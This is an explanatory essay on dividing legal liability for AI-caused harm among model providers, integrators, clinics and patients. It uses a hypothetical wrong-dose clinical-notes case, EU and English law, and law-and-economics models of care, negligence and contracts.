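# Dividing liability between AI model providers and the businesses that deploy their models

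## The parties in an AI supply chain and the three kinds of responsibility

A foundation model is an AI model trained for many uses, on which other firms build products. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others train these models and sell access to them, and a far larger number of businesses deploy them in anything from customer service to hospital software. When one of the resulting products injures someone, the loss can fall on the model's maker, the business that deployed it, or the injured person. Contracts, regulation and liability law all affect who bears it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarizes the standard that economists who study accident law use to judge the result. Liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost, and if several parties can each reduce it, any party that a rule shields from liability has too little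 incentive to spend on care.

The split between makers and deployers of models comes mostly from cost. In late 2024, Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, gave around $100 million as a conservative estimate of the cost of developing a model as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Few companies can spend that much, so many products rely on a handful of models, and a flaw in one model can appear in every product built on it. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, a paper for Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, quotes an open letter in which European civil-society groups warned that a single general-purpose system can underlie several hundred applications and that any failure in the foundation "will be present in the downstream uses". This is slightly overstated, because a downstream firm can catch some errors before they reach anyone, and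 much of the argument over liability is about who should pay for catching them.

### A wrong dose in a clinic's notes

In a hypothetical case, a small software firm sells medical clinics a product that drafts records of consultations. The firm pays $300,000 a year for access to the model that writes these notes. It buys this access from a model provider, a company that trains a foundation model and supplies it to others. A generated note at one clinic contains the wrong dose of a drug, and the patient suffers $5 million of harm, nearly seventeen times what the provider earns from the software firm in a year.

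The case is plausible. In 2023 Brown described a very similar chain, in which one company supplies a voice recognition model and a second builds it into a tool that checks lung X-rays and transcribes doctors' spoken comments. A hospital in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) buys the tool, and a patient is at the end of the chain.

### What each party can see and change

The model provider chooses the training data and carries out the safety training, a later stage that teaches the model to refuse some requests and handle others with care. It has usually tested the model more than anyone else, so it knows the most about how the model fails. But Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that developers know the limitations of their models but not how customers will use them. In the clinic case, the provider might know that its model sometimes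 garbles numbers and have no idea that a customer is using it to write down doses.

The next party in the chain may be a fine-tuner, a firm that trains the finished model further on narrower data, here perhaps clinical notes. Fine-tuning can make a model safer or less safe, depending on the fine-tuner's intent and how well the work is done, according to Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of an April 2024 workshop with the code-hosting company GitHub. The fine-tuner is often the same firm that builds the product, and many products involve no fine-tuning.

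The software firm is an integrator, meaning that it builds a product on somebody else's model and supplies that product to others. It writes the system prompt, the instructions sent to the model with every request. It also chooses the connected tools, such as a drug database, and could add a check that flags any dose outside the usual range. Reed and colleagues observe that integrators are often smaller and less technically capable than model developers, yet they adapt the model to the settings where harm happens.

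The next party is the clinic, the professional user, which knows the patient and decides whether a doctor reads each note before anyone acts on it. The clinic and the software firm are both deploying businesses, meaning firms that use someone else's foundation model in their own products or operations. The last party is the patient, who has no control over the system.

| Means of preventing harm | Who can change it | Who usually cannot see it |
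|---|---|---|
| Training data and safety training | Model provider | Everyone else, beyond what the provider publishes |
| Fine-tuning | Fine-tuner, through the provider's service if the provider hosts the model | Clinic, patient |
| System prompt | Integrator | Clinic, patient |
| Connected tools and automatic checks | Integrator, sometimes the clinic | Model provider, for the most part |
| Human review of the output | Clinic | Model provider; integrator, unless the product records it |
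| Monitoring of use | Whoever runs the model, and the integrator and clinic for their own part | Patient |

Each firm in an AI supply chain has limited sight of anything beyond the companies it has contracts with. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) calls this the "accountability horizon", a term it takes from work by Cobbe and colleagues in 2023. The clinic, for example, knows the software firm but may not know which model is inside the product. Reed and colleagues list three reasons why a risk created upstream stays hidden from the professional user. A supplier may keep it quiet for commercial reasons, the supplier may not know about it either, or the risk may arise only when two suppliers' technologies are used together and produce an error that neither would have produced alone.

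That last possibility complicates an attractive rule proposed in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), that whoever controls a layer of an AI product should be liable for failures in that layer. The layers range from the computers the product runs on up to the records of what it did. The rule works well enough for a plain defect in the training data. But suppose the model tends to copy the most recent number in a conversation, the software firm's prompt asks for the current dose, and the doctor happened to mention an old dose last. The failure could be attributed to either firm's layer, and each firm would blame the other's.

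Some evidence suggests that people inside these companies already think this way. Brown reports a study by Widder and Nafus, who interviewed 27 AI practitioners and found that they readily acknowledged harms but saw dealing with them as someone else's job, nearly always elsewhere in the production chain. We cannot tell from 27 interviews how much less care people take as a result, but the attitude is what one would expect when it is unclear who would have to pay for the harm.

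### "Provider" and "deployer" in EU law

The EU's AI Act, the Union's main law on the safety of AI, defines some of these terms differently. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a "provider" is anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model (the Act's name for a foundation model), or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name or trademark. So in the clinic case, the software firm would usually be the provider of an AI system, and the company that made the model would also be a provider. A "deployer" is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional capacity, which describes the clinic.

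Scholars do not use the Act's terms consistently. Reed and colleagues call its vocabulary unhelpful and reserve "deployer" for the firm in the middle that adapts the model. Hacker and colleagues also use the word for firms that apply a model to a specific use. In a sentence such as "deployers should bear the loss", the word can therefore mean the software firm in one text and the clinic in another.

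### Hosted models and downloadable models

How much a model provider can do about a customer's product depends heavily on how it supplies the model. The provider can keep the model on its own servers and let customers send requests through an API, an interface that programs use to communicate. Or it can publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download and run.

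A provider that hosts its model can log requests, filter answers, and slow down or cut off a customer. Only the provider can repair the model for every customer at once because, as Brown notes, only the developer controls the model's data and architecture in this arrangement. A provider that releases the weights loses most of these powers. It may attach a licence that forbids certain uses, but it has no way to watch for breaches, and downstream developers can train the safeguards away. Warning every user about a newly found flaw is also hard, because the provider would need to know who they are, and people can download and use a model without notifying anyone.

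Control over a downloadable model passes to whoever runs it. Cloud companies that host open models for paying customers can monitor use much as an application's developer can, according to Partnership on AI. If the software firm ran a downloaded model on its own machines, it would hold the logs and could keep using a version it had tested, whereas a hosting provider might replace the model it was using. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) argues that liability should shift with such changes in control, so that when a downstream firm removes a model's safety guardrails, the developer's share shrinks and the deployer's or user's share grows. Brown had earlier concluded that the more closely a developer holds its model, the more responsibility it should carry.

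Both positions are sensible, but they can make hosting sound more powerful than it is. A provider can spot a customer who is generating thousands of scam e-mails. A wrong dose is harder to spot, because "50 mg" is a normal dose of many drugs and the provider does not know the patient. Privacy law adds a further limit. Brown writes that under the rules in Britain and the EU, a provider that wants to improve its models using customers' data that includes health data will probably need the explicit consent of the people concerned. Hosting therefore puts the provider in a strong position to act against misuse and repeated faults, but a much weaker one to catch a single plausible mistake, which the clinic is better placed to notice.

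### Regulators, victims and business partners

"Responsibility" for an AI product can mean a duty owed to a regulator, liability to a victim, or a share of the cost under a contract between firms. People arguing about AI liability often switch between these meanings without saying so.

Duties to a regulator apply whether or not anyone gets hurt. Under the AI Act, for instance, companies must document, test and oversee certain systems, and an authority can penalise a firm that neglects this. Fines do not compensate victims, so if the software firm pays a penalty for poor documentation, the injured patient receives none of it.

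Liability to the victim arises from harm, and its purpose is compensation. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, written by Lavy, Munden and colleagues for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of lawyers, set out in July 2026 how existing English law would treat such claims. The statement is only a careful forecast, since very few AI liability cases have reached the courts. Whittaker, who sat on its expert group, explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* that it separates responsibilities people take on voluntarily, mainly by contract, from liability the law imposes on them. He adds that it takes its list of parties from the Ada Lovelace Institute: data providers, foundation model developers, application developers, hosting suppliers, users and affected third parties.

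Firms divide costs among themselves in their contracts, through promises about quality, limits on damages and agreements to cover each other's losses. The taskforce expects contracts to be the main way to allocate liability within the supply chain. That is true among the firms, but it does not cover liability to the patient.

A contract binds those who agreed to it, and the patient did not agree to the terms between the software firm and the model provider. If those terms cap what the software firm can recover from the provider at one year's fees, the patient can still claim $5 million from any company that the law makes liable. A waiver that the patient signed at the clinic could bind the patient, though many legal systems refuse to enforce such waivers for personal injury.

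Courts were slow to accept that an injured person could sue a company without having a contract with it. The American landmark is *MacPherson v. Buick*, decided in New York in 1916. MacPherson had bought his car from a dealer, and a wheel that Buick had bought from another manufacturer collapsed. The court held that Buick had to subject the car's parts to ordinary tests before putting it on the market, even though it had no contract with MacPherson. Brown considers the case a precedent for AI because the buyer and the dealer had no real insight into how the car was made. The case is also relevant because Buick had built another company's component into its own product. The European Union has now put the rule into legislation. Under its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, no contract term can limit or exclude a company's liability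 towards the injured person.

### From the patient's claim to the final bill

Five legal terms describe how the $5 million moves.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and so caused a foreseeable loss.

Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of carelessness. Under the EU directive, the patient has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

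Joint and several liability lets the victim recover the whole loss from any one of the liable parties. If the software firm and the provider are both liable, the patient can collect all $5 million from the provider, leaving the two companies to settle how to split the loss.

They then argue about recourse, the right of a party that has paid the victim to recover a share of that payment from others who are responsible. English lawyers call this contribution.

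An indemnity is a promise to defend another party against third-party claims and pay what that party owes on them. Unlike recourse, which can arise without any agreement, an indemnity exists only if one firm has agreed to give it to another.

Joint and several liability helps victims because they need not work out how much each party contributed to the harm. But *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* notes that each party's share is hard to prove when one company supplies the data, another trains the model, a third fine-tunes it and a fourth deploys it. The paper points to American law on the clean-up of polluted sites as a model, with each contributor liable for its share unless it can demonstrate otherwise. That would give every firm in the chain a reason to keep good records.

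In England the patient would probably claim against the clinic first. The taskforce gives the example of an NHS trust that uses an outside company's diagnostic tool. According to *AI liability*, a summary of the statement by the law firm A&O Shearman, the trust could be liable for a fault in the tool even if it had taken all reasonable steps, because a hospital cannot hand off its duty to keep patients safe. The trust would then have to seek contribution from the tool's developer. A developer of a narrow application may also owe the patient a duty directly if it knew or should have known that errors were likely, hard for clinicians to detect and harmful.

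A claim against the model provider is harder. The taskforce thinks it unlikely that a foundation model developer owes a duty of care for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses, given how many uses such a model has. But a provider that advertises its model to hospitals would struggle to argue that medical use was unforeseeable. Strict liability would not help the patient much in England either. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that it typically applies only where the AI is part of a tangible product, which a note-taking program is not. The EU directive treats software as a product, so a patient in Madrid could rely on a defect, while a patient in Manchester would have to prove carelessness.

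This puts the software firm in what A&O Shearman call the "squeezed middle". The clinic claims against it, and it can pass on only as much of the loss as its contract with the provider allows. Brown warned in 2023 that upstream suppliers will often be larger and that small firms may have little ability to negotiate, as they had already found with cloud services. If the whole loss falls on the software firm and the provider's terms cap recovery at a year's fees, the firm recovers $300,000 and must pay the other $4.7 million itself.

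## Which party can prevent harm at the lowest cost

The idea that a loss should fall on the party best able to prevent it comes largely from the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who called that party the "cheapest cost avoider" in his 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*. Calabresi wanted to minimize the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. On this view, some accidents are not worth preventing. For example, a precaution that removes a 1% yearly chance of a $5 million injury prevents $50,000 of expected harm a year, so it is not worth buying at $100,000 a year.

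The principle is easy to apply when everyone knows who the cheapest cost avoider is. When nobody is sure, Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, would put the cost on whoever can most easily get the right party to act, for example by paying that party. They add that efficiency is only one ground for choosing a rule, alongside the distribution of wealth and other considerations of justice. A patient may therefore have a good claim to compensation even if awarding it would prevent no accidents.

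Courts need a way to identify the cheapest cost avoider. Judge Learned Hand's well-known American test for negligence makes a party liable if a precaution would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. The judge or jury has to make this calculation. Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), in *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*, the Spanish version of an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, propose a less demanding test. The court would decide only which party was better placed to make the calculation and act on the result. That party would pay for the accident whether or not it had chosen sensibly. Since it also pays for its own precautions, it has good reason to compare the two costs carefully.

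Their analysis of warnings applies well to AI. They imagine a product that causes one user in a million to lose a leg. A warning does little for users who cannot tell whether they are the one at risk, or who have no substitute for the product. The manufacturer can develop a safer product or a test that identifies the people in danger, so it is usually the cheapest cost avoider even if it gave the warning. A notice that a language model can make mistakes has the same weakness, because the clinic still cannot tell which notes are wrong.

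### Care and the amount of activity

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) analyses mathematically how these two liability rules change behaviour. In the simplest version, from Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005), only one party can prevent the accident. Let x be that party's spending on care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and h the harm. The cost to society is x + p(x)h, and the best level of care, x*, minimises this total.

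A strictly liable firm pays for its own care and for every accident, so its expected cost is x + p(x)h and it chooses x*. Under negligence, the firm pays for an accident only if it spent less on care than the court's standard requires. If the court sets the standard at x*, the firm spends exactly that much, because spending less would make it liable for accidents and spending more would gain it nothing.

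Suppose only the software firm could prevent the wrong dose in the clinic's notes. With no precautions, the $5 million injury has a 2% chance of happening each year, an expected harm of $100,000. A check that flags unusual doses costs $30,000 a year and cuts the chance to 0.6%, or $30,000 of expected harm. The firm buys the check under either strict liability or negligence. Under strict liability, the check lowers its expected annual cost from $100,000 to $60,000, which covers the check and the remaining expected damages. Under negligence, the cost falls to $30,000, because a careful firm owes no damages.

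Negligence and strict liability differ in how much of a risky activity they encourage. In Shavell's example, careful taxi drivers under negligence owe nothing to the pedestrians they still hit, so fares leave out that harm and people take too many taxis. Under strict liability, fares include it. The same thing can happen with software. Suppose the note-taking product earns $50,000 a year before the firm pays for the check or for any injuries. Under negligence, the firm buys the check, keeps $20,000 and goes on selling, even though its patients face $30,000 of expected harm that nobody will compensate. Under strict liability, the firm would have to pay for that harm too. It would lose $10,000 a year and have to raise its price or withdraw the product.

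Shavell finds that, without help from the law, customers will reward careful sellers only if they know how risky each seller is. If diners know the average risk of food poisoning but cannot tell a clean kitchen from a dirty one, a careful restaurant cannot charge more than its rivals, so no restaurant has a reason to be careful. A clinic that cannot compare the error rates of rival products is in the same position.

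All this favours strict liability when one party controls the risk. When two parties affect it, Shavell proves that no liability rule based on their care and the harm can lead both to choose the right levels of care and activity. Each would choose the right amount of activity only if it bore the whole loss, and they cannot both bear all of it. His parties are a driver and a pedestrian, but the same problem arises when two firms share the cost of an injury.

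### When both firms' care matters

In the clinic case, the model provider can also spend $20,000 a year training the model to copy numbers more accurately. These figures are invented to show how the problem arises.

| Precautions taken | Yearly chance of injury | Expected harm | Cost of precautions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Provider's fix only | 1% | $50,000 | $20,000 | $70,000 |
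| Software firm's check only | 0.6% | $30,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| Both | 0.1% | $5,000 | $50,000 | $55,000 |

The provider's precaution is cheaper, but the software firm's brings the total cost lower, so the software firm is the cheapest cost avoider by Calabresi's standard. The lowest total, however, requires both precautions. As Shavell explains in a footnote to his 2005 survey, the search for one best party assumes that either party could prevent the accident alone with a single fixed precaution. That search fails here because neither the fix nor the check can prevent the accident alone.

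Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, separate cases by how precautions interact. At one extreme, one party's precaution replaces the other's, as when two barges are on a collision course and only one needs to turn. At the other extreme, each precaution makes the other more valuable. For example, a model that marks its low-confidence numbers helps little unless the software shows those marks to the doctor. The clinic example is in between. The provider's fix prevents $50,000 of expected harm on its own but only $25,000 once the software firm has its check, which still exceeds the fix's $20,000 cost.

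### Three ways to divide the loss

If the provider alone is liable, it pays for the fix, because that cuts its total cost from $100,000 to $70,000. The software firm owes nothing, so it doesn't spend $30,000 on a check. If the software firm alone is liable, it installs the check and the provider does nothing. The total is then $60,000, which is $5,000 a year more than necessary, unless the software firm can negotiate to pay the provider for the fix.

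The next table shows what each firm would pay in an average year for precautions and expected damages, under a fixed equal split and under a negligence rule. Under the negligence rule, a careless firm pays the whole loss if the other was careful, the firms split the loss equally if both were careless, and neither pays for the loss if both were careful.

| Precautions taken | Equal split: provider | Equal split: software firm | Negligence: provider | Negligence: software firm |
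|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Provider's fix only | $45,000 | $25,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| Software firm's check only | $15,000 | $45,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Both | $22,500 | $32,500 | $20,000 | $30,000 |

Under the equal split, once the software firm has its check, the provider pays $15,000 if it does nothing and $22,500 if it makes the fix, so it does nothing. Once the provider has made its fix, the software firm pays $25,000 without the check and $32,500 with it, so it leaves the check out. If the other firm does nothing, however, each would rather act and pay $45,000 than do nothing and pay $50,000. There are therefore two stable outcomes, and in each only one firm takes care. Each firm prefers the outcome in which the other acts. If each waits for the other to act, neither does, and the total cost returns to $100,000.

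No percentage split of the loss would make both the fix and the check worthwhile to the parties paying for them. With the check in place, the fix prevents $25,000 of harm and costs $20,000, so the provider would have to bear at least 80% of the loss to find it worthwhile. With the fix in place, the check prevents $45,000 of harm and costs $30,000, so the software firm would have to bear at least two thirds. Those shares add up to about 147%.

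Economists call this a dilution of incentives, because each firm pays the full cost of its own care but gets only part of the benefit. Guttel and Leshem show in *The Uneasy Case of Multiple Injurers' Liability* that the effect depends on how the precautions interact. When strictly liable parties share damages in proportion to their responsibility, they take too little care if one precaution can replace the other. They take too much if each precaution makes the other more valuable, because each party competes for a smaller share of the blame. The model and the dose check can partly replace each other, so the firms in the clinic case are more likely to take too little care.

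The negligence rule works much better. The provider pays $20,000 if it makes the fix and at least $30,000 if it does not, whatever the software firm does. The software firm pays $30,000 with the check and $50,000 without it, whatever the provider does. Both therefore take care, and the total cost falls to its minimum of $55,000. The rule is close to what Shavell calls comparative negligence, but his version splits the loss between an injurer and a victim according to how careless each was. He points out that the exact split hardly matters if courts set the standards correctly, because then nobody is careless.

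It matters that a careless firm pays the whole loss when the other was careful. *Joint Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz 1998) shows this with two companies that dump waste at the same landfill. If the standards are set correctly and liability is joint and several, both companies meet the standard. If a careless company owes only its own share, it dumps too much, because neither company pays for the rest of the loss. Similarly, in the clinic example, if a careless provider owed only half the loss when the software firm was careful, skipping the fix would cost it $15,000, less than the price of the fix.

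Even when both firms take care, the patient has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a $5 million injury and receives no compensation for it. The product's price therefore leaves out $5,000 of expected harm. The law could compensate the patient without reducing safety by making the two careful firms split this loss. The provider's total cost would then be $22,500 and the software firm's $32,500, and each would still pay less than if it stopped taking care.

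### What a court would have to know

Everything so far assumes that the court knows what care was reasonable. In the clinic case, it would need to know what each precaution costs and how much harm it prevents when the other firm is also careful. Suppose the provider's fix costs $28,000, but the court believes it costs $20,000 and requires it. The provider will comply, since carelessness would cost it $30,000, and society will spend $28,000 to prevent $25,000 of harm. If the court instead excuses a provider that could have made the fix for $20,000, only the software firm takes care, and the total cost is $60,000 instead of $55,000. Errors of this size do little damage compared with the $100,000 cost of no care at all. The greater danger is that the court cannot observe some kinds of care.

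Shavell gives the example of how often a driver looks in the rear-view mirror. Courts cannot find this out, so they cannot make it part of the negligence standard, and drivers have too little reason to do it. How thoroughly a provider's staff looked for errors in the training data may be just as hard to establish years later. Strict liability encourages care that courts cannot observe, because a firm must pay for the harm it causes however careful it was. But if the provider shares strict liability with the software firm, it pays for only part of the harm and has less reason to take that care.

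The firms, like the court, may not know which of them can prevent harm at the lowest cost. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa study accidents that either party could prevent, where neither knows what care costs the other. Care by one party lowers the expected damages for both, so each is tempted to leave it to the other. They call this the "tragedy of common safety". Fines avoid this problem because they don't depend on an accident happening. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa acknowledge that this solution assumes an ideal regulator, and an AI regulator would need much of the technical knowledge that courts lack. Their other remedy is to let a party that takes care recover costs from the other, which also benefits. The software firm could then charge the provider for part of its dose check.

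Another option is to charge each firm for all the extra harm it causes, an approach that Kornhauser and Revesz credit to Miceli and Segerson. In a simple version for the clinic case, each firm would pay the full $5 million after an injury. Both would then take care, and the court would not have to decide how much care was reasonable. But few legislatures are likely to accept a rule that makes two firms pay a total of $10 million for a $5 million injury, or $20 million if there are four firms in the chain.

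### How upstream choices affect downstream products

*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) found in two case studies that long AI supply chains make the court's job harder. Its opening example is an app that summarizes doctors' visits, using a language model that one company supplies and another fine-tunes on data from two hospitals. The paper compares the parts of an ordinary product to Lego bricks, which keep their shape when taken apart. The contributions to an AI product mix more like the ingredients of a blended soup, so it is difficult to tell afterwards which one caused a fault.

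Hopkins and colleagues' first case study concerns explanations of a model's decisions. A common method, LIME, makes small changes to the input and fits a simple formula to the changes in the output. A company at the end of a supply chain can apply LIME only to its own model, and must combine the result with explanations from its suppliers. Hopkins and colleagues prove that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the chain. They also built artificial chains of small neural networks and compared the combined explanations with ones made by querying the whole chain. The two agreed less as the chains got longer and as each model drew on more suppliers. A person who relied on the combined explanation to get a different decision also had to change more than necessary.

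The second case study tested whether choices made in a base model limit what later developers can do. The researchers trained more than 10,000 image classifiers to tell land birds from water birds. Water birds usually appear against water, so a classifier can learn to rely on the background. The team trained base models to treat the two backgrounds fairly, varying the definition of fairness and how strictly it was applied, and then fine-tuned them with a second set of fairness goals. The stricter the rule in the base model, the more accuracy the final model lost in becoming fair. The base model's definition of fairness also affected this trade-off more than the later developer's did. Fine-tuning could undo the original rule, but only by reducing accuracy or compromising the later developer's own goals.

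The experiments used small networks and pictures of birds, which differ greatly from a language model that writes clinical notes, and many integrators never fine-tune a model at all. The results therefore don't show how large these effects are in commercial products, but they give a reason to doubt that the cost of the software firm's check is fixed. Suppose the provider trains its model to write shorter notes, which makes doses harder to verify and doubles the cost of the check to $60,000. The total would then be $90,000 with the check alone, $85,000 with both precautions, and $70,000 with the provider's fix alone, which would now be the best option. A court that looked only at the software firm would rightly excuse it for having no check, but could easily overlook the provider's decision that made the check so expensive.

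### Which firm can prevent which harm

Some harms do not require such difficult calculations. Once we know what went wrong, we can often answer Calabresi and Hirschoff's question of which party was better placed to weigh the risk and act. A useful guide is Teichmann's proposal, in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), to assign duties by control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. Foreseeability matters as well as control because a model provider that cannot see a customer's product can still foresee general dangers such as disinformation or help with writing malware.

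The following table applies these ideas to six common kinds of harm. It is based on what each party controls, because the costs of prevention vary by product.

| Harm | Best placed to prevent it | Whose care also matters |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | Model provider and integrator | Clinic, by reading the notes |
| Leaked data | Whoever controlled the data at the point of the leak | Anyone who passed on data that the product did not need |
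| Weak resistance to misuse | Model provider | Integrator, by limiting who has access |
| Bad system prompt | Integrator | Model provider, by documenting how the model treats instructions |
| Use outside the intended field | Whoever chose that use | A supplier that could predict the use and block it |
| Missing human review | Clinic | Integrator, by making review easy |

The simplest case is a bad system prompt, which the integrator can test before release and change in minutes. Making the integrator solely liable sacrifices little prevention, because the provider could do almost nothing about the prompt. Weak resistance to misuse is mainly a reason to hold the provider liable. If users can easily get a model to write malware, better safety training protects every product built on that model, while each integrator can protect only its own. This argument for provider liability is weaker for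 downloadable models.

Invented facts, such as the wrong dose, are the hard case because the provider, the software firm and the clinic can each prevent some of these errors. If only one party were liable, the others would skip some precautions, so a negligence rule is most useful here.

Who could best have prevented a data leak depends on how it happened, so someone has to trace the leak before anyone can assign the loss. If the model repeats a private record from its original training data, the provider could have removed that record. If the software firm fine-tuned the model on clinic records and the model reveals one, the software firm was better placed to prevent the leak. The same is true if one clinic can open another clinic's notes, which is an ordinary failure of access control and may have nothing to do with the model.

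Calabresi and Hirschoff use a lawnmower to discuss liability for unintended uses. They argue that its maker should not have to pay when someone drives it along the pavement. But a label that warns against mowing among stones should not protect the maker from liability to a bystander hit by a stone, because people will predictably mow there anyway. In their view, liability depends on whether the maker could expect the use, and a ban in the instructions does not settle that. If a clinic used the note-taking product to choose treatments, the clinic would normally be the better judge of the risk, unless the software firm knew that many clinics did this and could have blocked it with a simple filter.

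Human review is mainly the clinic's job, but the individual doctor may be the wrong person to rely on, because busy doctors will sometimes approve a note without reading it. Calabresi and Hirschoff observe that an employer often knows that workers will sometimes handle equipment carelessly, and is better placed than they are to buy equipment that is hard to misuse. Similarly, the clinic can give doctors time to read, and the software firm can require them to confirm every dose separately before the product saves the note.

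## Whether private contracts undo the law's choice of who pays

The rules compared so far give different results only if the provider and the software firm cannot change the outcome by agreement. In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that if two parties can bargain at no cost, they will settle on the cheapest way of dealing with a harm, whichever of them the law makes liable. Coase thought costless bargaining unrealistic, but his argument shows what must be true for the law's choice not to matter.

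Suppose only the software firm is liable for the wrong dose, and it already runs its $30,000 check. The provider's fix would save the software firm $25,000 a year in expected damages and cost the provider $20,000. Any payment from the software firm to the provider between those figures leaves both better off, so they should agree on one, and the total cost falls from $60,000 to $55,000. If only the provider is liable, it makes the fix anyway. The check would then save the provider $45,000 and cost the software firm $30,000, so the provider pays for the check and the total is again $55,000.

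The price of access also adjusts to who is liable. Suppose the software firm is liable. It pays the provider $300,000 for access and $20,000 for the fix, and spends $30,000 on its own check and an average of $5,000 on damages, for a total of $355,000. If the law makes the provider liable instead, the provider has to cover the fix and the damages, so it raises its price by $25,000 and requires the software firm to run the check. The software firm then pays $325,000 for access and $30,000 for the check, which is again $355,000. A change in the law would therefore matter only until the contract was renewed.

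Hamada's *Liability rules and income distribution in product liability* (1976) was one of the first papers to apply this reasoning to products, according to Hua and Spier's *Product Safety, Contracts, and Liability* (2019). If buyers can see how safe a product is, they will pay more for a safer one, so the seller has a reason to make it safe even if the law never holds the seller liable. Hay and Spier's *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (2005) adds that the buyer and seller jointly bear the cost of the buyer's injuries, however their contract splits it, so both gain from preventing them.

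For this to work in the clinic case, both firms must know the risk, be able to negotiate, and be able to confirm that the other has taken the agreed precaution. Between them, they must also pay for the whole harm.

### Precautions the other firm cannot see

The software firm will not pay $20,000 for a fix if it cannot tell whether the provider made the fix. The firm has no access to the provider's training process, and accidents are too rare for it to learn from them. With the check in place, an injury would happen about once in 167 years without the fix and once in 1,000 years with it.

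Testing is more promising, because wrong doses in draft notes are far more common than injured patients. The software firm could run a few thousand recorded consultations through the model, count the errors, and pay the provider for a lower error rate. This would work as long as the provider kept serving the same model and the test resembled what doctors say. A small firm would also have to build the test.

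Alternatively, the provider could promise to pay part of any damages, which would give it a reason to take even the care that nobody can observe. But the provider may not be able to see whether the software firm's check is switched on. If neither firm can see what the other does, their contract can only split the loss, and no percentage makes both precautions worthwhile, whether the contract or the law sets it.

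Competition between providers does not necessarily help. Choi and Spier (2014), in *Should Consumers be Permitted to Waive Products Liability?*, study competing manufacturers whose precautions buyers cannot observe. A promise to pay damages would give a manufacturer a reason to be careful. But each manufacturer gains by promising less and charging less, because that offer attracts the buyers with the lowest risk. In the AI market, a firm that uses a model to summarize sales calls would take a cheaper contract without the promise. The promise would then become expensive, because the firms still asking for it would be those with higher risks, such as firms that use a model to record doses.

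The parties also have to know the risk. If the software firm believes that its check leaves only a 0.2% chance of injury, when the true figure is 0.6%, it will value the fix at $5,000 and turn it down. The provider could correct this belief, but it would have to tell its customer that the model is more dangerous than the customer thought. Hay and Spier note that economists have long treated such misjudgements as a reason to hold the maker liable. The maker then includes the expected damages in its price, so the buyer pays for the risk without having to estimate it.

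### Standard terms and market power

Bargaining over the fix gains the two firms a combined $5,000 a year. Two lawyers could cost that much in a day or two, so a small firm will usually accept the provider's standard terms.

Standard terms don't rule out a good result, though. The provider could offer every customer a more accurate model for an extra $22,000, and the software firm would buy it. Bargaining power alone doesn't prevent the improvement either. A provider that dictated its prices could charge the full $25,000 and keep the whole gain. That would be hard on the software firm, but patients would benefit just as much.

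Problems arise when a provider has many customers. Suppose the fix costs $2 million a year and saves 100 customers $25,000 each. The fix is worth making because it saves $2.5 million in total, but each customer would prefer the other 99 to pay for it. The provider can avoid this problem by selling the improved model as a separate version, if it can do so cheaply.

Hua and Spier show that when customers differ, a seller with market power can choose too little safety even if buyers can see exactly how safe the product is. In a simplified example, a provider must charge two customers the same price. One gains $50,000 a year from the model but loses $5,000 to its errors. The other uses it more heavily, gaining $75,000 and losing $25,000. To keep both, the provider can charge at most $45,000. A fix costing $3,000 per customer would halve the errors and save the customers $15,000 between them.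 But the light user would pay only $2,500 more for it, so the provider leaves it out.

The provider would not volunteer to cover the losses either. If it did, it could charge each customer $50,000, but it would owe $30,000 in damages, or $15,000 if it also spent $6,000 on the fix. Its yearly income would drop from $90,000 to $79,000 at best. Paying damages in effect gives a discount to the heavy user, who is willing to pay more. Hua and Spier conclude that in such a market only the law can raise safety, by imposing liability and limiting the seller's ability to disclaim it. They also find that if the customers who suffer the most accidents gain the least overall, the seller accepts liability voluntarily and invests the right amount in safety.

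This result holds only if the seller cannot tell its customers apart. Providers commonly charge by the amount of text a model processes, so heavy users already pay more. The problem remains when the provider cannot tell which requests are riskier, such as a request for a drug dose compared with one for a line of advertising copy.

### When the firms don't pay for the whole harm

Even if the two firms bargain perfectly, they will do only what is best for the two of them. Suppose that only the software firm is liable and that it has $1 million, so the patient cannot recover the other $4 million. With the check in place, the fix would now cost the firms $20,000 and save them only $5,000. The check is not worth buying either, because it costs $30,000 and would cut expected damages by only $14,000. The firms therefore do best by taking no precautions. They pay $20,000 a year in expected damages,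 and patients bear another $80,000 in uncompensated expected harm.

If the firms expected to pay $3 million after an injury, they would keep the check and drop the fix. They would keep both only if they expected to pay at least $4 million. So if compensation falls short by a fifth, the firms would drop one of the two precautions, however well they negotiate. The same happens if patients often fail to sue or cannot prove what went wrong.

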